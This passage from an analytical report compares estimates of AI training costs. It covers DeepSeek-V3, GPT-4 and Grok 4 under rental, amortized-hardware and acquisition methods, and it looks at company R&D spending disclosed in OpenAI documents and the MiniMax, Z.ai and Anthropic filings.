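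Amodei estimated that 50,000 Hopper chips, if the reports about them were true, had cost about $1 billion to buy, or about $20,000 each. That is roughly in line with SemiAnalysis's higher figure, which covers complete servers.

| Source | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | $5.576 million | V3's final run, at a rental price |
| Lambert's multiple, at $2 per GPU-hour | $17–28 million | V3's final run and experiments |
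| Lambert | about $500 million | One year of the company's operations |
| Amodei | about $1 billion | Purchase of 50,000 Hopper chips |
| SemiAnalysis | about $1.6 billion | Servers for 60,000 GPUs |
| SemiAnalysis | about $2.54 billion | The same servers and their operation, probably over four years |

Unlike most of the press, Amodei used the $1 billion to compare DeepSeek with other companies, and he compared V3 separately with another model. He wrote that DeepSeek had perhaps a half to a third as many chips as the large American laboratories, so its total spending was "not vastly different" from theirs. He took V3's reported cost of about $6 million at face value, while noting that outsiders could not verify the number of training tokens, and compared it with the few tens of millions spent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The popular claim that DeepSeek had done for $6 million what cost American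 companies billions compared the cost of one model with the total spending of companies.

Amodei also argued that the remaining gap in training cost was in line with the existing trend. The cost of reaching a given level of ability had been falling about fourfold each year, and Amodei estimated that the American models V3 nearly matched were seven to ten months older. Amodei judged V3 to be worse by about another factor of two, so a training cost eight times lower would have been on trend. Eight times $5.576 million is about $45 million, at the upper end of what "a few tens of millions" could mean.

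Amodei was hardly neutral, since he ran a competitor and advocated stricter export controls. He also relied on his own judgment that V3 was behind by a factor of two, and without it the expected saving would be a factor of three or four. But his distinction between a company's spending and a model's cost doesn't depend on that judgment, and it is the clearest correction anyone made in January 2025.

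### What DeepSeek had already disclosed

DeepSeek's defenders replied that the technical report said openly that the $5.576 million excluded earlier research and experiments. Lambert had written that the cited numbers were "not yet true". After a reader known as Teortaxes raised DeepSeek's statement, Lambert added a note quoting it and explaining that the criticism was mostly about the public's reaction.

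The reply shows that DeepSeek didn't hide the exclusions, but the final run still isn't a good measure of what V3 cost to develop. Lambert still considered it deceptive to price a model by the market rent of its final run, but called the GPU-hours very useful for judging efficiency. Lambert also said the small figure would be true at face value if DeepSeek had released its training data and code along with the weights, because another team could then repeat the run without repeating the research. DeepSeek didn't release the data and code, so a newcomer in 2025 still had to pay for much of that research.

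SemiAnalysis deserves the same defence as DeepSeek, because it had said that the GPUs were shared and served several purposes, and the press dropped those qualifications too. Deccan Herald's *How much did it cost to train DeepSeek?* (2025) gave the cost as "$1.3 bn, not $6 mn". It also said that much of this capital spending went on operating the clusters, although heise correctly reported operating costs as an addition to the price of the servers. Wccftech gave $1.6 billion for the same item, so SemiAnalysis may have revised its post soon after publication. SemiAnalysis was confident that hardware spending was at least $500 million, but CNBC's *DeepSeek’s hardware spend could be as high as $500 million* presented that figure as a maximum.

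### Later evidence about the fleet

The most direct evidence since then points to a smaller fleet. *DeepSeek: 1 NVIDIA GB300 GPU = 4 Huawei Ascend 950 GPUs* (2026), a report on the Serbian news site Naslovi.net, says that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in July 2026 that the company had computing equivalent to only 20,000 H100s, most of which had arrived in the previous month or two. DeepSeek would therefore have had fewer than 10,000 H100 equivalents in the spring of 2026, at most a little over a third of the 28,000 that SemiAnalysis's count implies for January 2025.

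High-Flyer may have kept many of the shared GPUs, some of the H20s may never have arrived, and DeepSeek may have retired its A100s, which could explain why Liang's number is lower than SemiAnalysis's estimate. Liang also had an incentive to give a low number, since a larger one would invite questions about where the chips came from. But Liang knows what is in the fleet, while SemiAnalysis had to infer it, so the 2025 estimate was probably too high unless High-Flyer held most of the chips.

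Reports of smuggled chips point the other way. In February 2026 a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, the generation after Hopper. US rules barred the sale of Blackwell GPUs to China. TBPN Digest's *Deepseek's next model reportedly trained on banned Nvidia Blackwell GPUs* (2026) summarised the story. Tom's Hardware described an alleged smuggling route in which shell companies equipped a data center in Southeast Asia, waited for the inspection, then dismantled it and took the servers to China. Nvidia called the reports far-fetched. Neither account gives a number of chips to compare with Liang's.

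The size of the fleet has almost no effect on the reconciliation with V3. If DeepSeek had a third as many chips in the same mix, it would have paid about a third as much for them and had a third as many GPU-hours. The cost of each hour, and so of V3's final run, would stay the same. A smaller fleet would mainly lower estimates of the company's total spending.

DeepSeek's next large purchase shows even more clearly that its fleet is not all for training. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) reported that DeepSeek plans to buy at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips. The Chinese news portal Phoenix (凤凰网) added in *国产替代NVIDIA加速！DeepSeek要打造最大昇腾集群* (2026) that Huawei's limited production could stretch delivery over more than a year. The July report counts four Huawei chips as equivalent to one Nvidia GB300, which makes the order equivalent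 to about 40,000 GB300s. DeepSeek intends to run its models on these chips and has no current plan to train on them, even though Huawei designed them with training in mind. A fleet-based estimate would still include the price of all 160,000 chips in the apparent cost of the next model DeepSeek trains.

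## GPT-4: one model priced several ways

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without disclosing the hardware it had used. Outsiders have since estimated the model's cost by almost every available method, and their figures range from $40 million to $800 million. Most of these figures come from a 2024 study by Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI and Stanford University. They applied several methods to the same data and published their formulas, so the effect of each choice is easier to see than in the DeepSeek dispute.

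The study covers 41 models, each among the ten most compute-intensive at its release. It stops at the end of 2023 and uses hardware and rental prices from 2015 to 2023, so its dollar figures are out of date. Its formulas are still the most complete public method for estimating the cost of a training run.

### How a chip loses value

The first step is to find what a chip cost, including its share of the cluster around it. Cottier and colleagues take the earliest price they can find for a GPU, multiply it by about 1.64 to cover the rest of the server, and multiply again by 1.23 to cover the network between servers. An A100 sold for $15,000 in 2020. With the A100's own server factor of 1.66 and the same network factor, it cost about $31,000 installed.

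The chip then loses value as newer ones improve. The study puts this loss at 0.14 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year, the rate at which GPU performance per dollar had been improving. A chip is therefore worth 72% of its original price after one year (10^−0.14) and 52% after two.

Value at start of training = acquisition cost × 10^(−0.14 × age in years)

The study measures a GPU's age from the date when buyers could first get that type of GPU, which it sets at 90 days after launch. The date when a developer bought its chips is rarely public.

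The last step charges the run for the value that the chips lose while it lasts:

Amortized cost = value at start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.14 × ln 10

Dividing by 8,760 converts chip-hours into chip-years. The natural logarithm of 10, about 2.3, converts the loss from powers of ten into an ordinary yearly rate, here 32%. This is a simplification, since a chip that loses value at a steadily shrinking pace would lose only 28% over a full year, but the difference is negligible for runs of a few months. The simplification also lets the researchers use chip-hours, which outsiders can estimate more often than the number of chips or the length of the run.

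The study's two hardware figures for GPT-4 are $800 million to acquire the cluster and $40 million in amortized cost with energy. The formula shows how both can be right. Suppose OpenAI used A100s and trained for three months. At $31,000 each, $800 million buys about 26,000 chips. The A100 became available in August 2020 by the study's rule, and OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, so the chips were about 1.75 years old when the run began. They had lost 43% of their value by then and were worth about $455 million. At 32% a year, they lost another 8% of that value, or $37 million, during the three-month run, which leaves about $3 million of the $40 million for energy.

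The result is only moderately sensitive to the depreciation rate. When Cottier and colleagues lowered the rate to 0.10, their cost estimates fell by 15% on average, and raising it to 0.18 increased them by 10%. The effect is limited because with a faster rate the chips lose a larger share of their value during the run but have less value left when it starts.

The formula ignores broken hardware because Nvidia replaces defective chips under warranty. The developers of BLOOM, an open multilingual model from 2022, had one or two failures a week on 384 A100s. Even at two failures a week, with each one destroying a chip, the average chip would have lasted 3.7 years.

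### Energy and rent

Energy averages only 9% of the amortized cost across the 41 models, compared with 44% for the chips, 29% for the rest of the servers and 17% for the network. To estimate the energy cost, Cottier and colleagues multiply the chip-hours by the server's rated power per chip and assume that GPU servers draw 75% of that power on average. They add 10% for cooling and power distribution in the data centers of the largest technology companies, or 25% elsewhere, and apply the average industrial electricity price for the year.

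The hard part of the rental method is choosing an hourly price. The researchers assumed that OpenAI used Microsoft's cloud and took the listed rate closest in date, with the discount for a three-year commitment. Few training runs last nearly that long, but when the researchers asked cloud providers for quotes, they learned that prices were negotiable and could be far below the public ones. They judged the three-year rate to be closest, on average, to what a developer would be offered.

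Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024*, a yearly survey of the field, first published the rental estimates. Only 48 of the 138 large models that qualified had enough public information to price. The report's chart gives GPT-4's cost as $78,352,034, which is more precise than the evidence can support.

GPT-4's rental figure is almost exactly twice its amortized cost, in line with the study's average. Part of the gap is the provider's profit. Rent also has to cover buildings, maintenance, data-center staff and interest on money borrowed to buy the hardware, all of which the amortized figure omits. The depreciation formula also counts only the hours a run uses, so the value that chips lose while idle isn't counted toward any model.

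Cottier and colleagues could check their methods against only two models with known costs. Meta's developers recorded 793.5 hours of training for OPT-175B, an attempt to replicate OpenAI's GPT-3, at about $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million in total. The rental method gave $1.5 million and the amortized method $0.7 million. For BLOOM, the final run's share of a €3 million grant was about $1.2 million, compared with $2 million by the rental method and $0.8 million by the amortized one. The rental method was therefore closer for OPT-175B and the amortized method for BLOOM. Both models cost far less than GPT-4, so these checks can't show with certainty how accurate either method is for a model of that size.

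### Adding the experiments and the staff

To estimate the cost of developing a model, the study multiplies the chip-hours of the final run by a factor between 1.2 and 4, with a median of 2.2. The factor covers experiments, failed attempts, evaluation and fine-tuning.

The evidence for this multiplier is thin. Training the smaller versions of GPT-3 took about 14% as much compute as the main run, which is a minimum because it excludes failures and other experiments. In the BLOOM project, smaller models took about 63% of the compute, so the total was 2.7 times the final run. OPT's developers put their total at roughly twice the final run. By one estimate, Meta's AI work overall involved half as much experimentation as training, though some retraining was counted as training. The upper limit of 4 is a judgment that a developer might need several large experiments before the final run. It now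 looks low, since Denain and Wu later found that final runs took 10% to 23% of research computing budgets at three companies.

Using this factor, the study estimates the amortized hardware cost of GPT-4's whole development at $90 million. That is a little over twice the cost of the final run, but the ratio reflects the factor's assumed median, so the estimate is not evidence of how much OpenAI experimented.

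Staff pay is a further cost. Cottier and colleagues estimated that pay for researchers, engineers and managers made up 29–49% of the full cost of GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. Excluding company shares, which are a large part of pay at AI companies, lowers the range to 19–33%.

These staff figures are the weakest in the study. For three of the four models, the researchers counted the contributors named in the model's paper and assumed that each had spent between 5% and 80% of full-time hours on the model. GPT-4's paper names 284 people, who would cost $19 million a year at the median workload of 20% and the median pay of $330,000, or $75 million at a workload of 80%. The pay data came partly from Google software engineers, and the researchers warned that this data might not suit a young company like OpenAI. Gemini Ultra had the highest staff share, but it also had 941 named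 contributors and unusually cheap hardware, because Google used its own chips.

The study does not count the cost of acquiring training data either. Hardware made up 47% to 64% of the development costs it does count for the four models, which implies a total of about $140 million to $190 million for GPT-4.

### GPT-4's figures side by side

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that training GPT-4 cost over $100 million, as Stanford HAI notes, but there is no breakdown of what that included. *Report on Frontier Model Training* estimates a total of about half a billion dollars, based mainly on public information about spending and investment. It puts the rent for the final run at only about $60 million, assuming the renter commits to the hardware for much longer than the run.

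| What the figure covers | GPT-4 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Final run, amortized hardware and energy | $40 million | Cottier and colleagues |
| Final run, at a long-term rental price | about $60 million | *Report on Frontier Model Training* |
| Final run, at a listed three-year rental price | $78 million | Stanford HAI |
| Final run and experiments, amortized hardware | $90 million | Cottier and colleagues |
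| "Training", contents unstated | over $100 million | Altman |
| Final run, experiments and staff | about $140–190 million | Derived from Cottier and colleagues' shares |
| Total based on company spending | about $500 million | *Report on Frontier Model Training* |
| Purchase of the hardware | $800 million | Cottier and colleagues |

A law with a $100 million cost threshold would have covered GPT-4 if it counted full development, but not if it counted only the final training run, whichever of these prices it used.

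Each number is also highly uncertain. Cottier and colleagues put the true amortized cost of a GPU-trained model at between 0.3 and 4 times their estimate, or $12 million to $160 million for GPT-4. The acquisition cost is less uncertain, with a range of $400 million to $1.6 billion. The ratio between the rental and amortized figures is more reliable than either figure, because both use the same chip-hours and an error there changes them by the same factor.

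Cottier and colleagues think which of these measures is right depends on the question. Amortized cost suits questions about the economics of training and running models over several years, while acquisition cost measures the capital at risk. Rental prices work well for tracking growth over time, since they showed costs growing 2.5 times a year, close to the 2.4 found with amortized costs. For the cost of a single frontier model, the researchers recommend amortized hardware plus energy wherever the data allow it. They want better evidence before making full development cost the default.

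Their recommendation does not quite fit GPT-4, because OpenAI rented its computing power and, according to Epoch AI, owned no significant amount of hardware even in 2024. The $40 million is closer to what the run cost the owner of the chips than to what OpenAI paid.

### The same method applied to DeepSeek-V3

Cottier and colleagues did not price V3 because it came out a year after their study's data ended. The estimates below are new calculations, shown with their formulas, and use an assumed price of $40,000 for each H800 installed.

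That price is plausible. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Readying H20 AI GPU for Chinese Market*, citing a Reuters source, says servers with eight H800s sold for around 2 million yuan at launch. This is about $35,000 per chip, or $43,000 with the study's allowance for networking. The calculation also assumes the chips were a year old when training began. Legal sales of the H800 to China ended in October 2023, about a year before the run.

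| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a chip after one year | $40,000 × 0.724 | about $29,000 |
| Value lost per GPU-hour | $29,000 × 0.322 ÷ 8,760 | about $1.07 |
| Amortized hardware cost of the run | $1.07 × 2.788 million GPU-hours | about $3.0 million |
| Acquisition cost | $40,000 × 2,048 chips | about $82 million |

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the methods behind its database, lists the power of a standard server with eight H100s as 10.2 kilowatts. With the study's 75% average draw and 25% overhead, each chip needs about 1.2 kilowatts and the whole run needs 3.3 million kilowatt-hours, which costs about $0.3 million at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. With energy included, the amortized cost of V3's final run is $3.2 million. DeepSeek's $5.576 million is 1.7 times as much, a slightly smaller gap than the study's average.

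Straight-line amortization over four years gives nearly the same answer, $1.14 per GPU-hour and $3.2 million before energy. The age of the chips matters more. The formula would give a hardware cost of $4.1 million if they had been new and $2.2 million if they had been two years old.

The table below shows how the hardware cost of the run changes with the price of a chip and the depreciation rate, assuming the chips are one year old.

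| Installed price per chip | 0.10 a year | 0.14 a year | 0.17 a year | 0.30 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | $1.7 million | $2.2 million | $2.5 million | $3.3 million |
| $40,000 | $2.3 million | $3.0 million | $3.4 million | $4.4 million |
| $60,000 | $3.5 million | $4.5 million | $5.1 million | $6.6 million |
| $100,000 | $5.8 million | $7.4 million | $8.4 million | $11.0 million |

The higher prices are realistic. Epoch AI estimates that an H100 cost $30,000 in 2023 without a server, and applying the study's two factors brings the installed cost to about $60,000. Chinese buyers sometimes paid far more. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's AI GPUs Are Selling for up to $70,000 in China* repeats a report that the price of an H800 had reached 500,000 yuan in some cases. With a server and networking at normal prices, such a chip would cost roughly $100,000. At that price, the 2,048 chips would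 have cost $205 million, but the final run would still have cost less than $8 million, including energy, at the study's depreciation rate.

DeepSeek's figure equals the amortized cost with energy if the installed price was about $71,000. If the price was lower, DeepSeek's $2 rent made V3 look more expensive than this method would, which is the opposite of what its critics suspected.

The factor of 1.2 to 4 for experiments changes the result more than most of these adjustments. At DeepSeek's rental price, it raises V3's cost from $5.6 million to between $6.7 million and $22 million, with a median of $12 million. At the amortized cost, the range is $3.9 million to $13 million. Lambert's estimate of $17 million to $28 million overlaps only with the top of the rental range, because his multiple covered only the experiments, not the final training run.

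None of these amounts includes staff or data costs. The factor comes from models that other companies trained between 2020 and 2022, and DeepSeek may have experimented more than those companies did, given how much of V3's design was new.

### What newer estimates change

In 2024, Cottier and colleagues projected that the most expensive publicly announced run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. More recent figures differ on whether costs have kept to that path. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, has training costs growing 3.5 times a year, well above the 2.4 times in the study by Cottier and colleagues. In *The price of the frontier*, the writer Dror Poleg used Epoch AI's database and found that the highest estimate had risen only about tenfold between GPT-4 and July 2026, which would put it at around $400 million and annual growth at about two times. Poleg's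 series includes only models for which Epoch AI has published a cost, so it could easily miss the largest recent runs.

The depreciation rate has also changed. Epoch AI now finds that AI chips' performance per dollar has improved by 0.17 orders of magnitude a year since 2023, which would raise V3's hardware cost from $3.0 million to $3.4 million. But according to its chip sales data, performance per dollar barely changed from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over the market.

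A harder problem for the formula is that it seems to overstate how fast the H100 lost value. In the same data, the price of a new H100 fell 13%, from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025, while the formula would have cut the chip's value by 48% in two years. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because a used chip sells for less than a new one, but the rise in H100 rents in early 2026 also suggests that the chip held its value better than the formula implies. If so, V3's run used up less than $3 million of the chips' value.

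The twofold gap between renting and owning disappeared in Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, a model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025. Epoch AI put the training at 246 million H100-hours, a rough figure because it rests on vague public statements by xAI. Renting at $1.90 to $2.20 an hour gave a median cost of $490 million. Owning the hardware, priced as depreciation plus electricity at 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, also gave $490 million.

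There are two likely reasons. Epoch AI used a rent close to the contract prices of the time rather than a large cloud company's listed rate. Its ownership cost was also much higher per hour than the $1.07 calculated above for V3, probably because of the price and age of the chips. For a chip that costs $60,000 installed, the 2024 study's formula gives $1.60 an hour if the chip is a year old and $2.21 if it is new.

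Grok 4's $490 million cost works out to $1.99 per GPU-hour by either method. At that price, V3's 2.788 million GPU-hours would cost $5.55 million, within 1% of the figure DeepSeek published.

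## Company accounts: how much of research spending is final runs

Cottier and colleagues assumed that development takes 1.2 to 4 times as much computing as the final run, but they had little evidence because few developers had disclosed what they spent on experiments. More evidence has since come from leaked OpenAI figures and the stock-market listings of two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. Total spending on research computing was probably more than four times the cost of the final runs at all three companies, and about ten times at OpenAI.

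### OpenAI's spending in 2024

Epoch AI began with press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown to investors in September 2024. The documents put OpenAI's spending for the year at $3 billion on training compute, $1.8 billion on inference and $1 billion on research compute. OpenAI was spreading the research cost over "multiple years", so the $1 billion was only part of it. Epoch assumed this meant two years and doubled the figure. It then added the $3 billion for training, since outsiders don't know where OpenAI draws the line between training and research. This gave a total of $5 billion for research and development (R&D) compute.

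The documents gave no cost for any single run, so Epoch estimated the final runs separately. It included models that OpenAI released or announced between the spring of 2024 and the end of March 2025, to allow for the delay between training and release. GPT-4.5 was by far the most expensive. Epoch knew more about the cluster used to train it than about its training FLOP, partly thanks to satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona. In the table below, the low and high inputs are Epoch's, each middle input is the geometric mean of the two, and the last row is the product of the inputs.

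| GPT-4.5's final run | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 chips | 40,000 | 63,000 | 100,000 |
| Days | 90 | 122 | 165 |
| Price per GPU-hour | $1.50 | $2.12 | $3 |
| Cost | $130 million | $390 million | $1.2 billion |

Epoch estimated that all the released models together accounted for 9.6% of R&D computing, or about $480 million, so GPT-4.5 probably makes up about four fifths of that. The estimates for the other models are less certain. For Sora Turbo, a video generator, Epoch's high estimate of training compute is a hundred times its low one.

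The 9.6% estimate therefore depends mostly on GPT-4.5. If all three inputs were at the high end, that run alone would have accounted for 24% of the R&D total, but that combination is unlikely. The two-year assumption matters less. Without the doubling, the total would be $4 billion and the final runs' share would be 12%. If OpenAI was spreading the research cost over three years, the total would be $6 billion and the share would be 8%.

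Epoch's calculation also mixes two kinds of price. The $5 billion is what OpenAI expected to pay for its computing, while Epoch valued the final runs at market rental rates. If OpenAI paid less than that, the final runs cost less than Epoch estimated and their share was even smaller.

The investor documents relied on projections for the last quarter of 2024, but Epoch found them plausible. OpenAI had revenue of about $3.7 billion that year and was losing a lot of money, which fits a computing bill of around $6 billion.

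OpenAI's spending has grown quickly since then. It was projected to spend about $9 billion on R&D computing in 2025. For 2026, it has committed to spend about $50 billion on computing for all purposes, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. If about half of that goes to research, as in 2025, OpenAI would spend about $25 billion on research computing. But Epoch's split between final runs and other research covers only 2024, and the ratio could easily have changed.

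### MiniMax and Z.ai

MiniMax and Z.ai (Zhipu) both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and disclosed their R&D computing costs in their prospectuses. Denain and Wu compared these costs with their own estimates for the models each company had released. They matched each year's spending to models released over a 12-month period that started one quarter later.

| Company | Period of spending | R&D computing | Final runs' share | Final runs | R&D computing ÷ final runs |
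|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $480 million | 10.4 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | about $27 million | 8.1 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | about $32 million | 4.4 |

The spending totals for the two Chinese companies are more reliable than OpenAI's because they come from official listing documents. MiniMax's total is the more complete of the two because the company has no training clusters of its own, as ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO* explains, and pays a cloud provider for nearly all of its computing. Z.ai's prospectus leaves out the cost of using its owned and leased equipment for research, so its true R&D computing cost is above $216 million, and the final runs' share could be below 12.3%.

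The cost of the final runs is much less certain. A large part of MiniMax's final-run cost comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, which Denain and Wu estimate at $5 million to $51 million. Leaving out the Hailuo models' final runs cuts the final runs' share of research spending to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%, and raises total spending to about 8 times the cost of the final runs. But the total still includes Hailuo's experiments, so 12.2% understates the share for MiniMax's other models.

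Denain and Wu are also inconsistent about reinforcement learning, which uses chips less efficiently than pre-training. They put it at 5% to 20% of peak speed in the main text, but use 1% to 10% for the simulation in their appendix. A lower percentage means more GPU-hours for the same FLOP, so the choice could noticeably change the estimated cost of models with a lot of reinforcement learning. They also applied one rental price to every model in each simulated trial, so an error in that price would shift all the estimates in the same direction instead of averaging out.

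These ratios compare spending in dollars. Experiments usually get less arithmetic out of each GPU-hour than a final run does, because chips wait between jobs and some jobs fail. If OpenAI's experiments did half as much arithmetic per dollar as its final runs, its R&D computing would be about 5.7 times its final runs in FLOP, compared with 10.4 times in dollars.

Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments, since they can learn from published papers, rumours and the leaders' models. MiniMax fits this expectation. Anthropic has accused it of large-scale distillation (training a model on another model's outputs) and counted more than 13 million exchanges with Claude. But Z.ai's share of research spending on final runs is close to OpenAI's. Three companies with such wide ranges are too little data to tell whether imitation saves research costs.

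### Comparison with the older range

All three central estimates are above the maximum of 4 that Cottier and colleagues used, and well above their median of 2.2. The comparison is inexact because Cottier and colleagues were trying to measure the computing that went into one model, while a company's R&D total also includes research for later models and for models it never releases.

In a fast-growing company, this difference inflates the ratio. OpenAI's R&D computing was growing by a factor of about 1.8 a year. If the research behind its 2024 models took place six months earlier than the calculation assumes, it would have cost about a quarter less, and the ratio would fall from 10.4 to about 8. Growth explains some, but not most, of the gap with the older range.

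The projects behind the older range may also have done unusually little work beyond their final runs. BLOOM's developers built one model, largely with known methods, and their total came to 2.7 times the final run. A commercial laboratory also has to look for untried methods.

Multiplying DeepSeek-V3's final-run cost of $5.576 million by MiniMax's ratio of research spending to final-run spending gives $25 million, and using OpenAI's ratio gives $58 million. The lower figure is close to the top of Lambert's range of $17 million to $28 million. The higher figure assumes that DeepSeek divided its computing as OpenAI did, for which there is no direct evidence. For GPT-4, the same two ratios raise the amortized cost of $40 million to about $180 million and $420 million. Cottier and colleagues estimated $90 million for hardware. The $420 million figure is doubtful because OpenAI was much smaller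 in 2022 than in 2024.

### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its Nasdaq listing, became public on 26 October 2026. A company with its own popular products is harder to analyse in this way because it uses the same kinds of chips for research and for customers.

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic recorded $8.945 billion of "compute and infrastructure" expense, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The trade publication R&D World puts Anthropic's R&D expense for the same six months at $9.74 billion. These figures can't be added together because they overlap by at least $1.7 billion. Their sum is $18.7 billion, but Anthropic's operating costs were only about $17 billion, based on its revenue of $16.286 billion and operating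 loss of $693 million.

That overlap is computing used for research, and an outsider would need the figure to repeat Denain and Wu's calculation. The totals only narrow it to between $1.7 billion and $8.9 billion. It is probably well above the minimum, because Anthropic also paid for sales and administration out of the same $17 billion.

Neither total is the cost of a single model. Compute and infrastructure expense was about 3.8 times as high as a year earlier, and much of the increase could have come from customers using models that Anthropic had already trained.

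Staff costs raise a similar difficulty. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September, but this number includes everyone from researchers to salespeople. Excluding staff shares and non-cash charitable donations turns Anthropic's operating loss into a profit of $1.6 billion, so those two items cost about $2.3 billion in six months. An estimate of full development cost that counted only cash salaries would miss a large expense.

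### How accounts treat research, chips and cloud contracts

Under US accounting rules, a company generally records research and development as an expense in the period when it does the work, so failed and successful runs reduce profit in the same way. With some exceptions for software, the finished model does not appear among the company's assets. Film studios must keep a running total of production costs for each film, but AI developers have no comparable duty for each model.

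International rules, which Hong Kong's follow closely, also treat research as an immediate expense. They require a company to record development costs as an asset once it can show, among other things, that the product is technically feasible and likely to bring in money. Two companies could therefore report different R&D expenses for similar work if one decided earlier than the other that its model had reached this stage.

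A company records chips that can serve several projects as an asset when it buys them. It then depreciates them over their expected life and charges research's share of the depreciation as an R&D expense, so reported research costs depend partly on a forecast of how long the chips will last.

The hypothetical laboratory from the start of this report bought 1,000 chips for $40 million and expected them to last four years. The table shows the effect of assuming six years instead, either at purchase or after two years of use. In the second case, the laboratory spreads the chips' remaining book value of $20 million over four more years.

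| | Four years | Six years from the start | Extended to six after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depreciation per year | $10 million | $6.7 million | $5 million |
| Cost per GPU-hour | $1.14 | $0.76 | $0.57 |
| Final run | $1 million | $0.67 million | $0.5 million |
| Final run and experiments | $4 million | $2.7 million | $2 million |

The laboratory has paid the same $40 million in every column, but a final run that cost $1 million in the second year would cost $500,000 in the third, using the same chips for the same number of hours. For DeepSeek-V3, assuming $40,000 per installed chip, amortizing the hardware over six years instead of four would reduce the hardware cost of the final run from $3.2 million to $2.1 million.

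A company that rents chips doesn't have to estimate how long they will last, but long contracts create other complications. If the company pays by the hour, it records the expense as it uses the computing. If it pays in advance, the payment is an asset until the provider supplies the computing. If the contract gives it control over particular machines, accountants may treat the contract as a lease, which puts the right to use the machines on the balance sheet and spreads the cost over the term.

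A commitment to buy computing in later years usually doesn't count as an expense yet. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's commitments at roughly $800 billion, about 45 times its annual computing expense at the rate of early 2026. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) lists Amazon, Google, SpaceXAI and Broadcom among the suppliers. Almost all of that spending will appear as an expense in later years, and much of it will pay to run models that do not exist yet.

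One of the contracts shows how hard it can be to assign such payments to a training run. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, cites SpaceX's prospectus for an agreement worth $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, which either side can cancel. If Anthropic used a fifth of that capacity for a two-month run, the run's share of the fee would be $500 million. If the other chips stood idle while Anthropic prepared the run, anyone calculating the run's cost would have to decide whether to include the idle time.

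### DeepSeek's unpublished accounts

DeepSeek has not published accounts, though it may do so soon. In September 2026 it hired the investment bank CITIC Securities to prepare a listing on Shanghai's STAR Market, a board for technology companies, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly hires CITIC Securities for Shanghai STAR Market IPO* (2026). In July, 钛媒体's *DeepSeek传筹备IPO，中国AI头部公司融资狂飙* had reported that the company aimed to finish its financial reports by the end of December and apply to list in late 2026 or early 2027. A Chinese prospectus normally covers three full years, so it should include 2024, when DeepSeek trained V3.

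Until then, the best figures come from the news outlet The Information, and *冲刺IPO的DeepSeek并不缺钱* (黄, 2026) repeats them. DeepSeek spent about 1.2 billion yuan on AI infrastructure in 2025 and about 11 billion yuan in the first seven months of 2026, counting both rented servers and purchased chips. At 7.2 yuan to the dollar, those amounts are about $170 million and $1.5 billion.

The 2025 amount is a third of the $500 million a year that Lambert had estimated for running the company. The two aren't directly comparable, because the 2025 amount leaves out staff and depreciation on chips that DeepSeek already owned. But it suggests that DeepSeek was still spending modestly a year after V3.

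The 2026 figures also show how far spending and reported cost can diverge. DeepSeek had revenue of about 475 million yuan in those seven months and a net loss of about 715 million yuan, so its expenses, after any other income, were roughly 1.2 billion yuan. If it had recorded all 11 billion yuan of infrastructure spending as an expense, it would have lost more than 10 billion. Most of the money must have gone to chips, equipment or advance payments that DeepSeek will charge to later years. Critics and defenders of DeepSeek could therefore cite research costs that differ by a factor of about nine, depending on whether they use infrastructure spending or reported expenses.

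### Dividing research between models

Even complete accounts would not show the cost of a single model, because an experiment may improve several models or none. DeepSeek, for example, used the same memory-compression method in both V2 and V3.

Suppose a company spends $100 million on research computing in a year and releases two models. Model A's final run costs $8 million and model B's costs $2 million. The company spends another $30 million on experiments for A, $10 million on experiments for B, $30 million on a training method that both models use, and $20 million on a project it abandons.

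| Rule | Model A | Model B | Charged to neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each model's own run and experiments | $38 million | $12 million | $50 million |
| The same, plus half of everything else | $63 million | $37 million | none |
| All research, in proportion to the final runs | $80 million | $20 million | none |
| Own costs, with the shared method charged to B because B used it first | $38 million | $42 million | $20 million |

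Every rule has a plausible justification. Charging each model only for its own experiments is the easiest to audit, but it leaves half of the spending unassigned. Charging research to the first model that uses it makes B more expensive than A, although B's final run is a quarter the size of A's. It also gives the company a reason to try new methods on a small model first, so that the larger one looks cheap.

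The estimates of $25 million to $58 million for V3 multiply the cost of its final run by a company-wide ratio. This method assigns each model a share of the company's research spending in proportion to the cost of its final run. That is reasonable for a company's average model but can be badly wrong for a single one, especially a small model that introduced an expensive new idea or a large one that reused old ideas.

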